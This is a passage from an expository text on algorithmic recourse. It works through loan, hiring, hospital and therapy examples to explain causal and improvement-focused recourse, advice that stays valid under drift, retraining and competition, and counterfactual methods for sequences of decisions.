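Another alternative aims to make the applicant a better borrower. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) sets out all three targets in the same form. Ŷ = 1 means that the model accepts the person, and Y = 1 means that the person really is qualified, for example because she would repay the loan. The notation do(a) means carrying out action a, with all its knock-on effects, and t is the probability of success that the advice has to reach.

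Nearest accepted input: minimise cost(x, x′) subject to Ŷ(x′) = 1.

Causal recourse: minimise cost(x, a) subject to P(Ŷ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

Improvement-focused recourse: minimise cost(x, a) subject to P(Y = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

For the loan applicant, the first target leads to the advice to earn 20 more, because 20 × 0.05 is the missing point. Now suppose that each extra 1 of income adds 0.3 to her savings. Each unit of extra income then raises her score by

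0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.08,

and she needs only 1/0.08 = 12.5. Her income rises to 52.5 and her savings to 13.75, which gives a score of exactly zero. To end up with the record that the first method recommended, an income of 60 and savings of 10, she would have to earn 20 more and spend all of it.

Counting knock-on effects can also overturn a proof that no route exists. The applicant who could earn at most 10 more and save at most 4 more seemed able to gain at most 0.9 points. But if the 4 comes from selling her car, she can also save 3 out of the raise, and she gains 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 points.

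The figure of 12.5 assumes that she saves 0.3 of her raise. If she saves only 0.1, each unit is worth 0.06 points and she needs 16.7 units. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that more data will not remove this uncertainty. When the features a person changes affect other features, nobody can in general guarantee the result without knowing the true equations.

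The proof uses two models in which a hidden number, equally likely to be anything from 0 to K, partly determines an outcome. In certain cases, the outcome equals the hidden number in one model and K minus that number in the other. Across a population, both models produce the same distribution of outcomes, even in a randomised experiment. But for an individual whose hidden number is 0, the outcome in those cases is 0 in one model and K in the other.

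Karimi and colleagues therefore replace the guarantee with a probability. One of their methods averages over many equations that fit the data and requires the expected result to clear the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. Another makes no assumption about the form of the equations and estimates the average effect of an action on similar people. Both methods still require knowing which features affect which others. On synthetic and partly synthetic loan data, methods that relied on a single estimated model often recommended actions that failed or required more effort than necessary.

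A cautious bank might recommend that our applicant get a raise of 16.7 when 12.5 would probably be enough. The extra 4.2 makes approval more certain, but she may not think it is worth the effort. Someone who can reapply next month for free might prefer to aim for the smaller raise, while someone who has to change jobs would want better odds of approval.

Causal recourse can still recommend actions that change a model's prediction without changing the condition it predicts. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that admits visitors without a test certificate if a model predicts that they do not have Covid. A visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops. This counts as causal recourse because the drops do relieve the cough, but the visitor is just as infectious. Improvement-focused recourse is limited to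 actions on the causes of the condition itself, such as getting vaccinated.

They argue that this serves both sides. If a bank guarantees approval for actions that don't improve an applicant's ability to repay, it commits itself to wrong decisions, but without a guarantee the applicant may put in the effort for nothing. A real improvement should still count in the applicant's favour if the bank later replaces its model with another accurate one.

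The third target also needs the most knowledge. The loan formula describes how the bank scores people but not what makes them repay, so it cannot give a figure comparable to 20 or 12.5. The bank would need a causal model that includes repayment. A person can also become more likely to repay without the original model's score reflecting it. When the advice draws on facts about the individual that the model does not consider, König and colleagues propose that the bank judge the new application using the old record, the new record and the recommended action.

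Applicants may also object that they asked for a loan, not for help improving themselves. König and colleagues concede that gaming a model can be justified if the model serves a morally questionable purpose. Their argument is stronger in ordinary lending, because a borrower who gets a loan she cannot repay is also worse off.

### Costs that the data do not contain

Dividing by typical variation lets the program compare changes in income and savings, but the resulting distances may not reflect how hard each change is for the applicant. Suppose a second bank uses the same formula, but its customers' savings vary twice as much, so that the MAD for savings is 10. Saving 10 more now counts as a distance of 1, less than the 1.33 for earning 20 more, so the advice switches from income to savings even though nothing about the applicant has changed. Barocas and colleagues make this objection to every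 method that gets its scale from the training data, and it applies to percentiles too. Finding out whether such distances match what people find easy requires experiments with people.

They also object that features are not actions. "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working more hours or changing jobs, and each affects the record differently. Suppose the bank's formula also gave 0.1 points for every year in the current job, with the constant adjusted so that the applicant still starts at −1. If she leaves a job she has held for five years for a better-paid one, she loses half a point and needs a raise of 18.75 instead of 12.5. If the explanation mentioned only income, she could not know this.

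The time each change takes also matters. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a person could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for another six months. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the person might as well wait. Someone who needs the money now and has a better-paying job offer would do better to take it.

In some models, a change also helps only up to a point. A model might give higher scores to people who have been in their job for two to four years than to those who have stayed for five or more. An applicant who follows the advice to stay longer could then stay too long and get a lower score.

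A change can also affect parts of the applicant's life that the application doesn't cover. Staying in a job may improve her credit score but mean giving up better health insurance elsewhere. A higher income has benefits beyond the loan, so she might sensibly choose it even if the program ranks it second. The bank knows little about this. It could collect information about her health, family and plans, but Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because she would have to give up privacy to get advice that respects her choices. They compare it with revealing private matters to a lawyer, but a lender, unlike a lawyer, has no duty to act in the client's interest.

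### Asking people what they can do

The bank can avoid some of the guessing by asking a few questions before it computes the advice. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, distinguish two kinds of answer. A hard constraint removes a feature that the person cannot act on. A soft constraint expresses how difficult the remaining ones are or how far they can move. Causal recourse then becomes

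minimise costᵤ(A; xᵤ) subject to approval, A ∈ Fᵤ and a plausible result,

where u is the user, A is the action and Fᵤ contains only what that user can do. The cost adds up the changes in the features acted on, each multiplied by a personal difficulty weight.

With the first bank's figures, a raise of 12.5 has a difficulty score of 12.5/15, or 0.83, and saving 10 more has a score of 2. If the applicant says that raising her income is three times as hard as saving, the raise's score triples to 2.5 and the program recommends saving. If she looks after a parent and cannot work more, a hard constraint rules out the raise whatever its score.

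Budde and colleagues consider asking people to sort features into those they can and cannot act on, rank the ones they can act on by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score. None of these methods requires anyone to write down a cost function.

They also distinguish a person's actions from the effects of those actions. An applicant with nothing to sell may say that she cannot increase her savings. If the program then freezes the savings field, it will recommend that she earn 20 more. If it only stops recommending other ways to save, her savings can still grow with her income, and earning 12.5 more is enough.

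In experiments on synthetic and real data, accounting for people's personal limits made the recommendations worse. Hard constraints in particular could make them much less plausible and less likely to change the decision. Soft constraints did less damage, but they did not stop the program from recommending changes to the features that people least wanted to change. Accounting for the limits also revealed differences between social groups in how demanding and how plausible the advice was. An audit that assumes everyone can make the same changes would miss these differences.

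Budde and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, since a false answer would only get them worse advice. This is reasonable if the bank uses the answers only to give advice. But an applicant has a reason not to say "I cannot work more hours" if she suspects it might count against her.

The questions have other limitations. The weighted sum counts the difficulty of each change separately, but someone who could either work longer hours or study for a degree may not be able to do both. People may not know how hard a change will be until they try it, and a difficulty score does not record when they need the money. If the answers rule out every route to a loan, the program can only report that.

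Answering questions can take time, reduce an applicant's privacy and require them to find documents. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) takes these burdens into account. The applicant starts with only basic information and provides more step by step. The method chooses each further item by weighing how much it would add to the explanation against the burden of providing it. It also estimates whether advice based on partial information is already reliable enough to act on. On seven datasets, it required substantially fewer items than existing methods, with comparable accuracy. The bank therefore needs less private information, but it still decides how to use what it receives.

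### Properties that no method can combine

The applicant who lost credit for leaving her old job had followed incomplete advice. It named what to change and left out what to keep. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, show that this difficulty is partly a matter of logic. They define nine desirable properties of a method that generates counterfactual explanations and prove that seven particular sets of them are impossible to satisfy together. One of these sets has three members:

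- Success: the method gives at least one explanation for every case.
- Novelty: the explanation contains only values that the person does not already have.
- Strong Validity: everyone with the values in the explanation gets a different decision from the original one, whatever their other features.

A small example shows why Novelty, Strong Validity and Success conflict. A hypothetical lender approves people who have either a credit card or an overdraft, but rejects those who have both or neither. An applicant with neither asks what would change the decision. "Get a card" is new to her, but it does not guarantee approval, since people with both a card and an overdraft are rejected. "Get an overdraft" fails for the same reason, and getting both also leads to rejection. No other new values exist, so no explanation satisfies both Novelty and Strong Validity, and Success fails.

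A designer can give up any one of the three properties. Without Success, the method would sometimes return no explanation. Without Novelty, it could return "get a card and stay without an overdraft", which is reliable but includes something already true of her. Without Strong Validity, it could return "get a card", which works as long as nothing else changes. Amgoud and Cooper show that explainers based on the smallest distance, the most common kind, give up Strong Validity.

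The theorem rules out a method that succeeds for every model, but a particular model may still allow all three properties. In the original loan formula, "an income of 50 and savings of 15" consists entirely of new values and gives a score of exactly zero. It settles the decision because the formula has no other features. An explanation that named new values for dozens of features would be hard to use. Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a list of the features that must not change, or recommending slightly more than the minimum to leave the applicant some room for other changes.

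## Checking that the advice still works after the user has acted

Recommending slightly more than the minimum also gives the applicant some protection against changes outside her control, but she may need more. Advice is valid if following it produces the promised outcome, and the methods so far mostly test this against the model and the world as they are on the day she asks. She will act on the advice over months or years, during which her circumstances may change, the bank may retrain its model, other applicants may take the available places, and the advice itself may change what the next model learns.

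### When the world drifts

The applicant in the earlier example has a score of −1, so the bank tells her to gain 1.0 point. Over the next year she raises her income by 20 (thousand dollars), which is worth exactly that. But prices also rise, and she has to take 4 out of her savings to pay her bills. She reapplies with an income of 60 and savings of 6, and her score is

0.05 × 60 + 0.10 × 6 − 4 = −0.4.

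She needed 1.4 points, not 1.0. The bank has not touched its formula, and she did what it asked.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues study this kind of failure in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024). They keep the model fixed and let people's features follow a trend. In their simplest example, the trend is steadily downward, so the longer a person takes, the more she needs to change. If our applicant loses 0.1 points a quarter, she needs 1.1 points after three months and 1.4 after a year. The right advice therefore depends on when she will reapply.

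De Toni and colleagues build this date into the problem. If the applicant asks at time t and her action takes full effect τ steps later, the program should

minimise E[cost(x̂, x)] subject to E[f(x̂)] ≥ 1/2,

where x is her record at time t + τ if she does nothing, x̂ is her record at that time if she acts, f is the model's estimated probability of a good outcome, and E is an average over possible futures. Simply recalculating the advice when she comes back would not solve the problem, because the new advice would take time to follow as well. Someone who spends years on a degree may return to find that she now needs a 10 percent raise, and the requirement can move again while she works on that.

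Chance alone can make advice tailored to one person fail. Individual causal recourse infers the applicant's unobserved factors, such as the $2,500 of savings that her salary did not explain, and assumes they will stay the same. But within a year she may fall ill or inherit money. De Toni and colleagues prove that nobody can calculate exactly how an action will affect an individual in the future unless these factors never vary. In their simulations, individual advice failed more often as they increased the random variation, even when there was no trend and the true equations were known.

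Advice based on averages over similar people is less affected by chance. It stays optimal if the world is stationary, meaning roughly that the averages and variability of people's features do not change over time. If there is a trend, the best action can depend on the date. A provider could add a safety margin, but De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend and delay will use it up. A margin of 0.2 points would have been enough for our applicant for six months.

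Their own algorithm replaces the fixed margin with a forecast. It generates many possible versions of the applicant's record at the chosen date, finds the one in which the current recommendation does worst, adjusts the recommendation for that case, and repeats. It needs a model of how people's features will change and how those features affect one another. It also assumes that the bank will keep the same decision model. The provider has to run it separately for each date the applicant is considering.

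De Toni and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated histories based on three datasets, to which they added trends. Every method used the same causal model, estimated from data up to step 50. The table shows the percentage of recommendations that worked at steps 50 and 100.

| Dataset | Step 50: best other method | Step 50: with forecast | Step 100: best other method | Step 100: with forecast |
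|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 99 | 98 | 97 | 96 |
| Reoffending | 100 | 100 | 87 | 78 |
| Loans | 92 | 82 | 39 | 72 |

The forecast made a large difference only for loans, where the result also varied widely between runs. In the loan dataset, a trend affected income, and the algorithm advised people to change their income while the other methods did not. For reoffending, the forecast underestimated the trend, and with a perfect forecast the algorithm beat the alternatives. The comparison is demanding because a provider would not know beforehand which of the six alternatives would do best. But the trends were artificial, and nobody has yet tested the method on real people who reapplied. Banks have records of people who reapplied but rarely share them.

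### When the bank retrains its model

Retraining can invalidate advice even if the applicant's circumstances change exactly as planned. Suppose the bank refits its formula to this year's loans and gets

score = 0.055 × income + 0.08 × savings − 4.

Under the old formula, an applicant could reach zero by either earning 20 more or saving 10 more. Under the new one, an applicant who earned 20 more scores 0.1 and gets the loan, while one who saved 10 more scores −0.2 and does not. Neither could have known which change would still work. Retraining can invalidate advice even when the data stay the same, because training often involves some randomness. In their 2025 paper on performative validity, König and colleagues cite several studies in which this happened.

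One response is to recommend a change that a whole range of plausible models would accept. If the range contains only these two formulas, an applicant who prefers to save must save 12.5 instead of 10. The extra 2.5 is unnecessary if the bank keeps its old formula. *Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier research that found a general trade-off between keeping the required effort low and making advice withstand such changes. It also describes a method that lets people choose how much extra effort to put into security. This seems right to me, but the protection covers only the models that somebody thought to include.

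De Toni and colleagues show that, for a linear model, the instability of the advice has an upper limit that depends on how much the model's weights and people's records change. A bank can measure how much the weights have changed by comparing its archived models.

### When applicants compete for limited places

A university with 500 places ranks its applicants and admits the top 500. The cut-off is the score of the last person admitted, so it depends on who applies. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four candidates for two places. Both rejected candidates get advice on how to reach the cut-off of 0.51, and both follow it. In the next round, a stronger newcomer takes one place, which leaves one place for the two who followed the advice.

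Fonseca and colleagues measure this problem with "recourse reliability", the share of people who got a place among those who followed advice and reached the previous cut-off. If c people do this and there are k places, reliability cannot exceed k/c. With 10 places and 40 such people, at least 30 will not get a place, however carefully the provider worked out the advice.

To see how reliability develops, Fonseca and colleagues simulated 50 rounds of applications, starting with 100 applicants. Each round had 10 places and 8 to 12 newcomers, and they ran each setting 20 times. In the simplest version, a rejected applicant either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. The cut-off hardly moved, but reliability tended to fall. It was close to zero when at least about half of the rejected applicants acted and at least nine newcomers arrived per round, because more people reached the cut-off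 than there were places. The first round leaves 90 rejected applicants, so if half of them act, 45 people reach the cut-off for the next 10 places. Those who miss out are still waiting in the following round.

In other versions, people could do more or less than the advice asked. When fewer newcomers arrived than there were places, the cut-off fell over time. The advice was then reliable, but people who followed it had worked harder than necessary.

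The simulated applicants had two randomly generated features, so these results describe how queues behave, not any particular university or bank. They are also less relevant to a lender that approves everyone above a fixed score than to one with a limited amount to lend.

Ceccon and colleagues try to produce advice that still works when applicants compete. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices in a simulation and receives a numerical reward based on the results. One part of their program picks a target score for the rejected applicants, and another works out what each person should change to reach it. The reward is higher when targets are similar for everyone and when the advice stays reliable over a set number of rounds, which gives people time to act. It also rises with feasibility, the share of advised applicants who make the recommended changes and reapply.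 Otherwise, the program could achieve high reliability by setting targets that almost nobody reaches.

The simulation is more realistic than the earlier one because people can give up, delay or fail to make a change. The program balanced reliability and feasibility better in it than existing methods did. But advice cannot add places, so to be 90 percent reliable with ten places a round, the program has to set the target so high that no more than 11 people reach it. The simulation treats features as independent, so it cannot show whether a change makes anyone a better candidate.

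### Gaming and improvement

Advice that changes a model's prediction without improving the applicant can stop working once the provider retrains the model on people who followed it. König and colleagues describe a company that screens applicants for a software job. Its model has learned that qualified people often have a master's degree in software engineering or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The company therefore advises rejected applicants to get the degree or publish code regularly. The degree teaches them something, but free tools can publish trivial changes every day, and if many applicants use them, GitHub activity stops indicating skill. The retrained model no longer uses it, and the applicants who followed that advice are rejected again.

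Researchers distinguish gaming, which changes only the model's prediction, from improvement, which also changes the thing the model predicts. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score as an example of gaming. De Toni and colleagues imagine a university that counts the books in an applicant's home. Buying 1,000 books would help the application, but it wouldn't help the student unless they read them.

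As with the books, the same entry in a record can result from real improvement or from gaming. Someone who publishes code every day to practise will become a better programmer. Advice that names only the feature leaves her to choose between improving and gaming, and gaming usually takes less effort. Some providers keep their criteria secret to prevent gaming, but advice like this encourages it.

### When the advice changes the data

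König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts everyone whom the original model would accept after following it. In symbols,

Ŷnew(x) ≥ Ŷ(x)

for every record x that the advice covers, where Ŷ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. This must hold whatever share of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. The definition assumes that the new model makes the best possible use of the data and that the company keeps the same threshold.

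The advice stays valid if applicants who followed it are as likely to be qualified as applicants who reached the same record without it. Adding them to the data then doesn't change how likely someone with that record is to be qualified. If they are less likely to be qualified, adding them lowers that likelihood, possibly below the decision threshold.

König and colleagues prove that, if there are no unobserved common causes, the advice can become invalid in only two ways. Both involve effects of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, as opposed to causes, such as a degree:

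- The advice tells people to change an effect.
- The model or the advice method uses an effect to decide whom to reject or what to recommend, even if the recommended action changes a cause.

Advising users to change an effect rather than a cause can be dangerous. For example, a psychiatric hospital might use a model to decide whether a patient may spend the day outside. The model adds a long-term score to the score from a short examination that day. Higher scores mean lower risk, and the model lets the patient out if the sum is at least zero. A patient with a long-term score of −1 therefore needs +1 in the examination. Half of the patients who reach this total without advice are safe to go out. But if patients get +1 by learning which answers to give, the result gives no information about their risk, and the long-term score alone implies a 16 percent chance that they are safe. After retraining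 on such cases, the model relies less on the examination and again rejects the patients with long-term scores below zero who followed the advice.

### How advice to get a degree can fail

Changing a genuine cause is safer, but König and colleagues construct an example in which it fails too. Half of the applicants for a job have a degree. Each applicant also has a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among the others only the qualified are. The company accepts applicants with a given combination of degree and GitHub activity if at least half of the people with that combination are qualified.

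| Record | Share qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, active on GitHub | 55% | Accept |
| No degree, active on GitHub | 100% | Accept |
| No degree, not active | 0% | Reject |

The rejected applicants all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they get a degree, those above 0.45 become qualified, which is about 18 percent of them (0.10/0.55). They also all become active on GitHub, so the original model accepts them all.

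Now suppose the company retrains its model on 1,000 records, of which 200 come from people who followed the advice. Of the 800 earlier records, 400 belong to people with a degree, 220 of whom are qualified. Among the 200 who followed the advice, about 36 are qualified. In total, 256 of the 600 people with a degree are qualified, or 43 percent. (König and colleagues' appendix gives 48 percent, which leads to the same decision.) The new model therefore rejects everyone with a degree, including people who had one all along. By the same arithmetic, the advice would fail even if only a little over 7 percent of the records came from people who followed it.

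The degree did make some people qualified, but the company used GitHub activity to identify applicants with low autonomy and then moved them into a group where that activity no longer indicates low autonomy.

Improvement-focused recourse, which recommends actions that are likely to make a person qualified, can avoid this mistake, depending on how the company estimates the chance of success. If the company requires a 50 percent chance and estimates it from each applicant's own record, the estimate is 18 percent and the company does not recommend the degree. If it uses the average effect of a degree on all applicants, the estimate is 55 percent and the company recommends it.

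### What restores the guarantee

A company could rule out both kinds of failure by ignoring effects in its model and its advice. But effects are often good predictors, so the model might become much less accurate without them, and whoever writes the explanations may be unable to change the model. König and colleagues therefore identify two assumptions. Under either one, advice to change only causes stays valid even if the model uses effects.

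One assumption is that the unobserved influences are drawn again before the person reapplies. This is plausible for the psychiatric patient, whose mood may depend on that day's weather and whose examination may contain different questions, but not for the job applicant, whose autonomy stays the same.

Under the other assumption, the unobserved influences can stay the same, but the record must reveal as much about them after the action as before. For example, suppose a test score is the sum of a person's hidden talent, luck and a known contribution from education. Subtracting the contribution from education leaves talent plus luck, whether or not the person has got a degree. Many simple models in which influences add up or multiply have this property. The GitHub example does not, because activity reveals something about autonomy only in people without a degree.

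König and colleagues then compared the methods in five artificial settings and one based on real college grades. Each setting had one cause and one effect. They retrained the model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice, and measured how the acceptance rate of such people changed. In the college setting, the rate fell by 81 percentage points for nearest-input counterfactual explanations and by 79 to 81 points for the two versions of causal recourse, but did not change for improvement-focused recourse.

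In four of the artificial settings, the methods that changed effects lost between 85 and 98 points. In the fifth, individual causal recourse lost 16 points and the other two methods about one point each. Improvement-focused recourse lost nothing in any setting, including three that did not meet the second assumption. But König and colleagues made effects easier to change than causes so that the methods would give different advice. The experiments show how badly advice to change effects can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

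### Whether repeated retraining settles down

A retrained model leads to new advice, which changes the data again. Avasarala and colleagues study whether this cycle converges to a performatively stable model. If a bank uses such a model, lets people respond and retrains on the results, it gets the same model back. Their framework accounts for how each action affects a person's other features and their true qualification.

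On partly synthetic loan data, retraining from scratch each round settled quickly when people responded weakly to the model, but failed to settle at several higher response strengths. This can happen when a model gives credit card accounts a high weight, people open dummy accounts, and the next model gives accounts a low weight. People then stop opening them, accounts become informative again, and the weight goes back up. On data from 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, retraining from scratch settled within a few rounds at every response strength tested. Adjusting the model slightly each round instead made steady progress on both datasets.

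The resulting models outperformed one that ignored people's responses, and the gap was larger when the responses were stronger. However, the mathematical guarantee covers only responses many millions of times weaker than the strongest ones in the experiments. The method also requires a known causal graph. Everyone gets the same recommendation, because the formula for the recommended action does not depend on the applicant's record. The work is therefore more useful to a bank choosing a model than to an applicant who wants advice.

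Dobiczek (2025) proposes changing the search for advice instead, by adding a penalty for the burdens that one person's recourse places on others. This could make the advice last longer but also more demanding for an applicant who did nothing to cause the problem. Dobiczek argues that the parties involved should share these burdens.

### Checks before giving advice

A provider can test for most of these failures before it tells anyone what to do.

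1. Replay old cases. Take people whom the bank rejected two years ago, work out what advice its old model would have produced, and see whether today's model accepts the resulting records. Then use the records of people who actually reapplied to find out how much their other features drifted in the meantime.
2. Retrain the current model several times with different samples of the data and different random starting points. If some versions reject the advised record, recommend a larger change or a different route.
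3. Compare the number of people likely to follow the advice with the number of places. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a provider can measure how many people apply, how many reapply and how much they improve. It can then simulate future rounds and tell applicants their percentage chance of success if they make the changes by a certain date. A university might also use the simulation to decide how many places to offer.
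4. Sort the features into causes and effects of being qualified, and recommend changes only to causes. König and colleagues advise providers to recommend only actions that can improve an applicant's qualification. If the model uses effects, the provider should also estimate the chance of improvement from the applicant's own record, since the average can mislead, as it did with the degree.
5. Try out the advice on a small group and compare them with people who already had the same record. If those who followed the advice repay their loans less often, add similar cases to the training data in increasing numbers and retrain the model each time. This gives an estimate of how many people can follow the advice before it stops working.

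## Comparing futures when one decision leads to another

Most of the advice described so far names a change to a record, but people often need several steps to make it. To earn more, an applicant may have to study, then move to another city, then change jobs, and each step affects how hard the next one is.

Naumann and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation*, search for ordered plans of this kind, which they call sequential counterfactuals. In their example, a 19-year-old with a high school education wants a higher salary. Getting a degree changes the person's education and, because it takes four years, raises their age to 23. They also cut their working hours while studying and increase them again afterwards. An ordinary counterfactual explanation compares only the first record with the last. Working hours are the same in both, so it would not show that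 the person has to live on a part-time wage while studying.

### How the order changes the cost

Naumann and Ntoutsi calculate the cost of each step as

cost = effort × discount,

where the discount is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on what the person has already done. If two circumstances affect a step, the method averages their discounts. Suppose someone outside the United States plans to get a degree, move there and become a software developer. Studying abroad is cheaper, so the degree has a discount of 0.5 before the move and 1 after it. Finding the job is easier for someone who lives in the US and for someone with a degree. Each of these circumstances contributes 0.5 if it holds and 1 if it does not.

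Efforts of 5 for the degree, 15 for the move and 10 for the job reproduce the totals in the paper:

- Move, job, degree: 15 + (10 × 0.75) + 5 = 27.5
- Degree, move, job: (5 × 0.5) + 15 + (10 × 0.5) = 22.5

Both plans lead to the same final record. Without the discounts, every order would cost 30, and the program would have no basis for choosing one over another.

Naumann and Ntoutsi search for plans with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates with others and adds random new ones. It looks for plans that take little effort, stay close to the original record and do not change the same feature too often. They tested it on 100 people each from census data about income and German credit data, but later had to drop 15 from the credit data. The algorithm typically found seven plans per person for income and four for credit, while an earlier method found only one. Its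 lowest-effort plans usually took less effort than the earlier method's on the income data and about the same on the credit data. This comparison covered only plans of one or two steps, because the earlier method was too slow for longer ones.

With the discounts switched on, the algorithm never recommended increasing capital gains before getting a degree. But Naumann and Ntoutsi had written the discounts by hand, including one that made capital gains easier to increase after more education. The result shows that the search uses the discounts it is given, but real people might face different ones. Naumann and Ntoutsi could not construct a meaningful set of discounts from the actions available in the credit data.

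These plans also assume that every step succeeds. Someone who gets the degree and moves may still not find the job, and would then need a different next step. Advice for such cases has to be a policy, which gives a next step for each situation the person might reach.

### Two treatments and one patient

Uncertainty also makes it harder to learn from a sequence of decisions that ended badly. Suppose a patient is no better after 20 sessions of therapy, and the therapist wants to know which few sessions would have been worth handling differently. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents a method for answering such questions.

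They describe the therapy as a Markov decision process. At each time t, the patient is in a state sₜ, the therapist takes an action aₜ, and the patient moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Each step earns a reward R(sₜ, aₜ), which is higher when the patient is doing better, and the outcome is the sum of the rewards.

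The probabilities are enough to plan for a new patient. Working out what would have happened to this patient if the decision had been different also requires knowing how the patient responded, because the response gives some information about that patient. The same is true in a simpler case with only one decision.

Suppose treatment A works for 50 percent of patients and treatment B for 70 percent. A doctor can tell a new patient that B has a 70 percent chance of success. Another patient has already had A, and it failed. What is the chance that B would have worked if the doctor had given it to this patient instead?

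Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe a threshold model that gives an answer. Each patient has a hidden number U, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which stands for everything the data leave out. A treatment works if U is no higher than its success rate, so patients with a low U are easier to treat. A works up to 0.5 and B up to 0.7. Since A failed, this patient's U must be between 0.5 and 1. B would have worked if it is between 0.5 and 0.7, so the chance is

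(0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4.

The chance is lower than 0.7 because A's failure suggests that the patient is hard to treat. This assumes that B would have worked for everyone whom A cures. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity, and Oberst and Sontag describe it as plausible but untestable.

Other models fit the same success rates. A patient's response to B might be unrelated to their response to A. Or the treatments might suit opposite kinds of patient, so that A works when U is at most 0.5 and B works when U is above 0.3.

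| Assumption | B would have worked for a patient whom A failed | B would have failed a patient whom A cured |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients are easy to treat with both | 40% | 0% |
| Responses are unrelated | 70% | 30% |
| Treatments suit opposite patients | 100% | 60% |

In every row, A works for half of all patients and B for 70 percent. As in the proof about recourse by Karimi and colleagues, even a randomised experiment could not show which row is right, because nobody sees how the same patient would have responded to the other treatment. Given only these success rates, the chance that B would work for the patient whom A failed could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and the threshold model gives the lowest value.

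Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, make the same point about robots. The data also don't determine how often switching to another action would do harm. In every row of the table, B is better by 20 percentage points on average, but the share of A's successes that B would have lost ranges from none to 60 percent.

A doctor deciding what to try after A has failed has an easier question, because researchers can give B to patients in that position and count how many recover. That share may differ from all three figures in the table, since the illness may have progressed or A may have had lasting effects. But it is more useful for choosing the next treatment than an estimate of what B would have done earlier.

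### Keeping the patient's luck the same

Depression has more than two levels, so Tsirtsis and colleagues need a model for several possible outcomes. They use the Gumbel-max structural causal model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced. It picks the next state as

sₜ₊₁ = the state s with the highest value of log P(s | sₜ, aₜ) + Uₛ.

Each possible state's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number Uₛ, and the state with the highest score is selected. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution because this makes each state's chance of being selected exactly equal to its probability.

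To find out what would have happened under a different action, the program first draws a set of random numbers that would have led to the state the patient actually reached. These numbers represent the patient's luck at that step. The program keeps them, replaces the probabilities with those for the other action, and checks which state results. Repeating this many times gives the probability of each alternative outcome.

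The Gumbel-max model rules out some strange answers. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible states, which can be applied to a patient who ended up in state 2. Under another action, the probability of state 2 would have stayed at 25 percent, that of state 3 would have fallen from 30 to 25 percent, and that of state 4 would have risen from 20 to 50 percent. Under one model that matches these probabilities exactly, the patient would have ended up in state 3, even though the other action makes state 3 less likely. Under the Gumbel-max model, the patient could only have stayed in state 2 or moved to state 4.

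Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. The outcome can change to another state only if the new action multiplies that state's probability by more than it multiplies the probability of the state that occurred. With only two outcomes, this implies monotonicity, so the Gumbel-max model also gives 0.4 for the patient for whom A failed. Stability makes the answers more intuitive, but data still cannot distinguish the Gumbel-max model from others that produce the same probabilities.

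### Finding the few decisions that mattered

A therapist could not learn much from an explanation that changed all 20 sessions. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore allow at most k changes to the actions actually taken and maximise the average outcome within that limit.

The best change at session 12 may depend on how the patient would have responded to a change at session 10. So the method finds a policy, which chooses an action based on the session number, the patient's state and the number of changes already used. Simulating this policy repeatedly can produce several explanations for the same patient.

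The method uses dynamic programming, which solves the end of the problem first and works backwards. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average reward that the therapist could have obtained in the last r sessions, starting from state s with c changes left. At each session the program compares two options:

- Keep the actual action a: R(s, a) + the average of h(s′, r − 1, c).
- Change to another action a′: R(s, a′) + the average of h(s′, r − 1, c − 1).

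Here s′ is the next state, and the averages use the counterfactual probabilities for this patient. The program keeps and records the better option. When no changes are left, it has to use the action that was actually taken.

This means the program does not have to examine each of the roughly 1.2 million ways to change up to three of 20 sessions when there are 11 possible actions. With n states, m actions, T sessions and k changes, the number of calculations grows in proportion to n²mTk, which is 16,500 for 5 states, 11 actions, 20 sessions and 3 changes. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the best possible, provided the causal model is right.

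They applied the method to data from a clinical trial in which 77 people with mild to moderate depression received cognitive behavioural therapy. They excluded four people who had attended fewer than ten sessions. The others had up to 20 weekly sessions, each with a theme chosen by the therapist, and filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms each time. The states were five levels of severity and the actions were 11 themes.

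Changing up to three sessions improved the average outcome only modestly for most patients, but by more than 3 percent for a fifth of patients. According to Tsirtsis and colleagues, this suggests that most therapists' choices were almost optimal.

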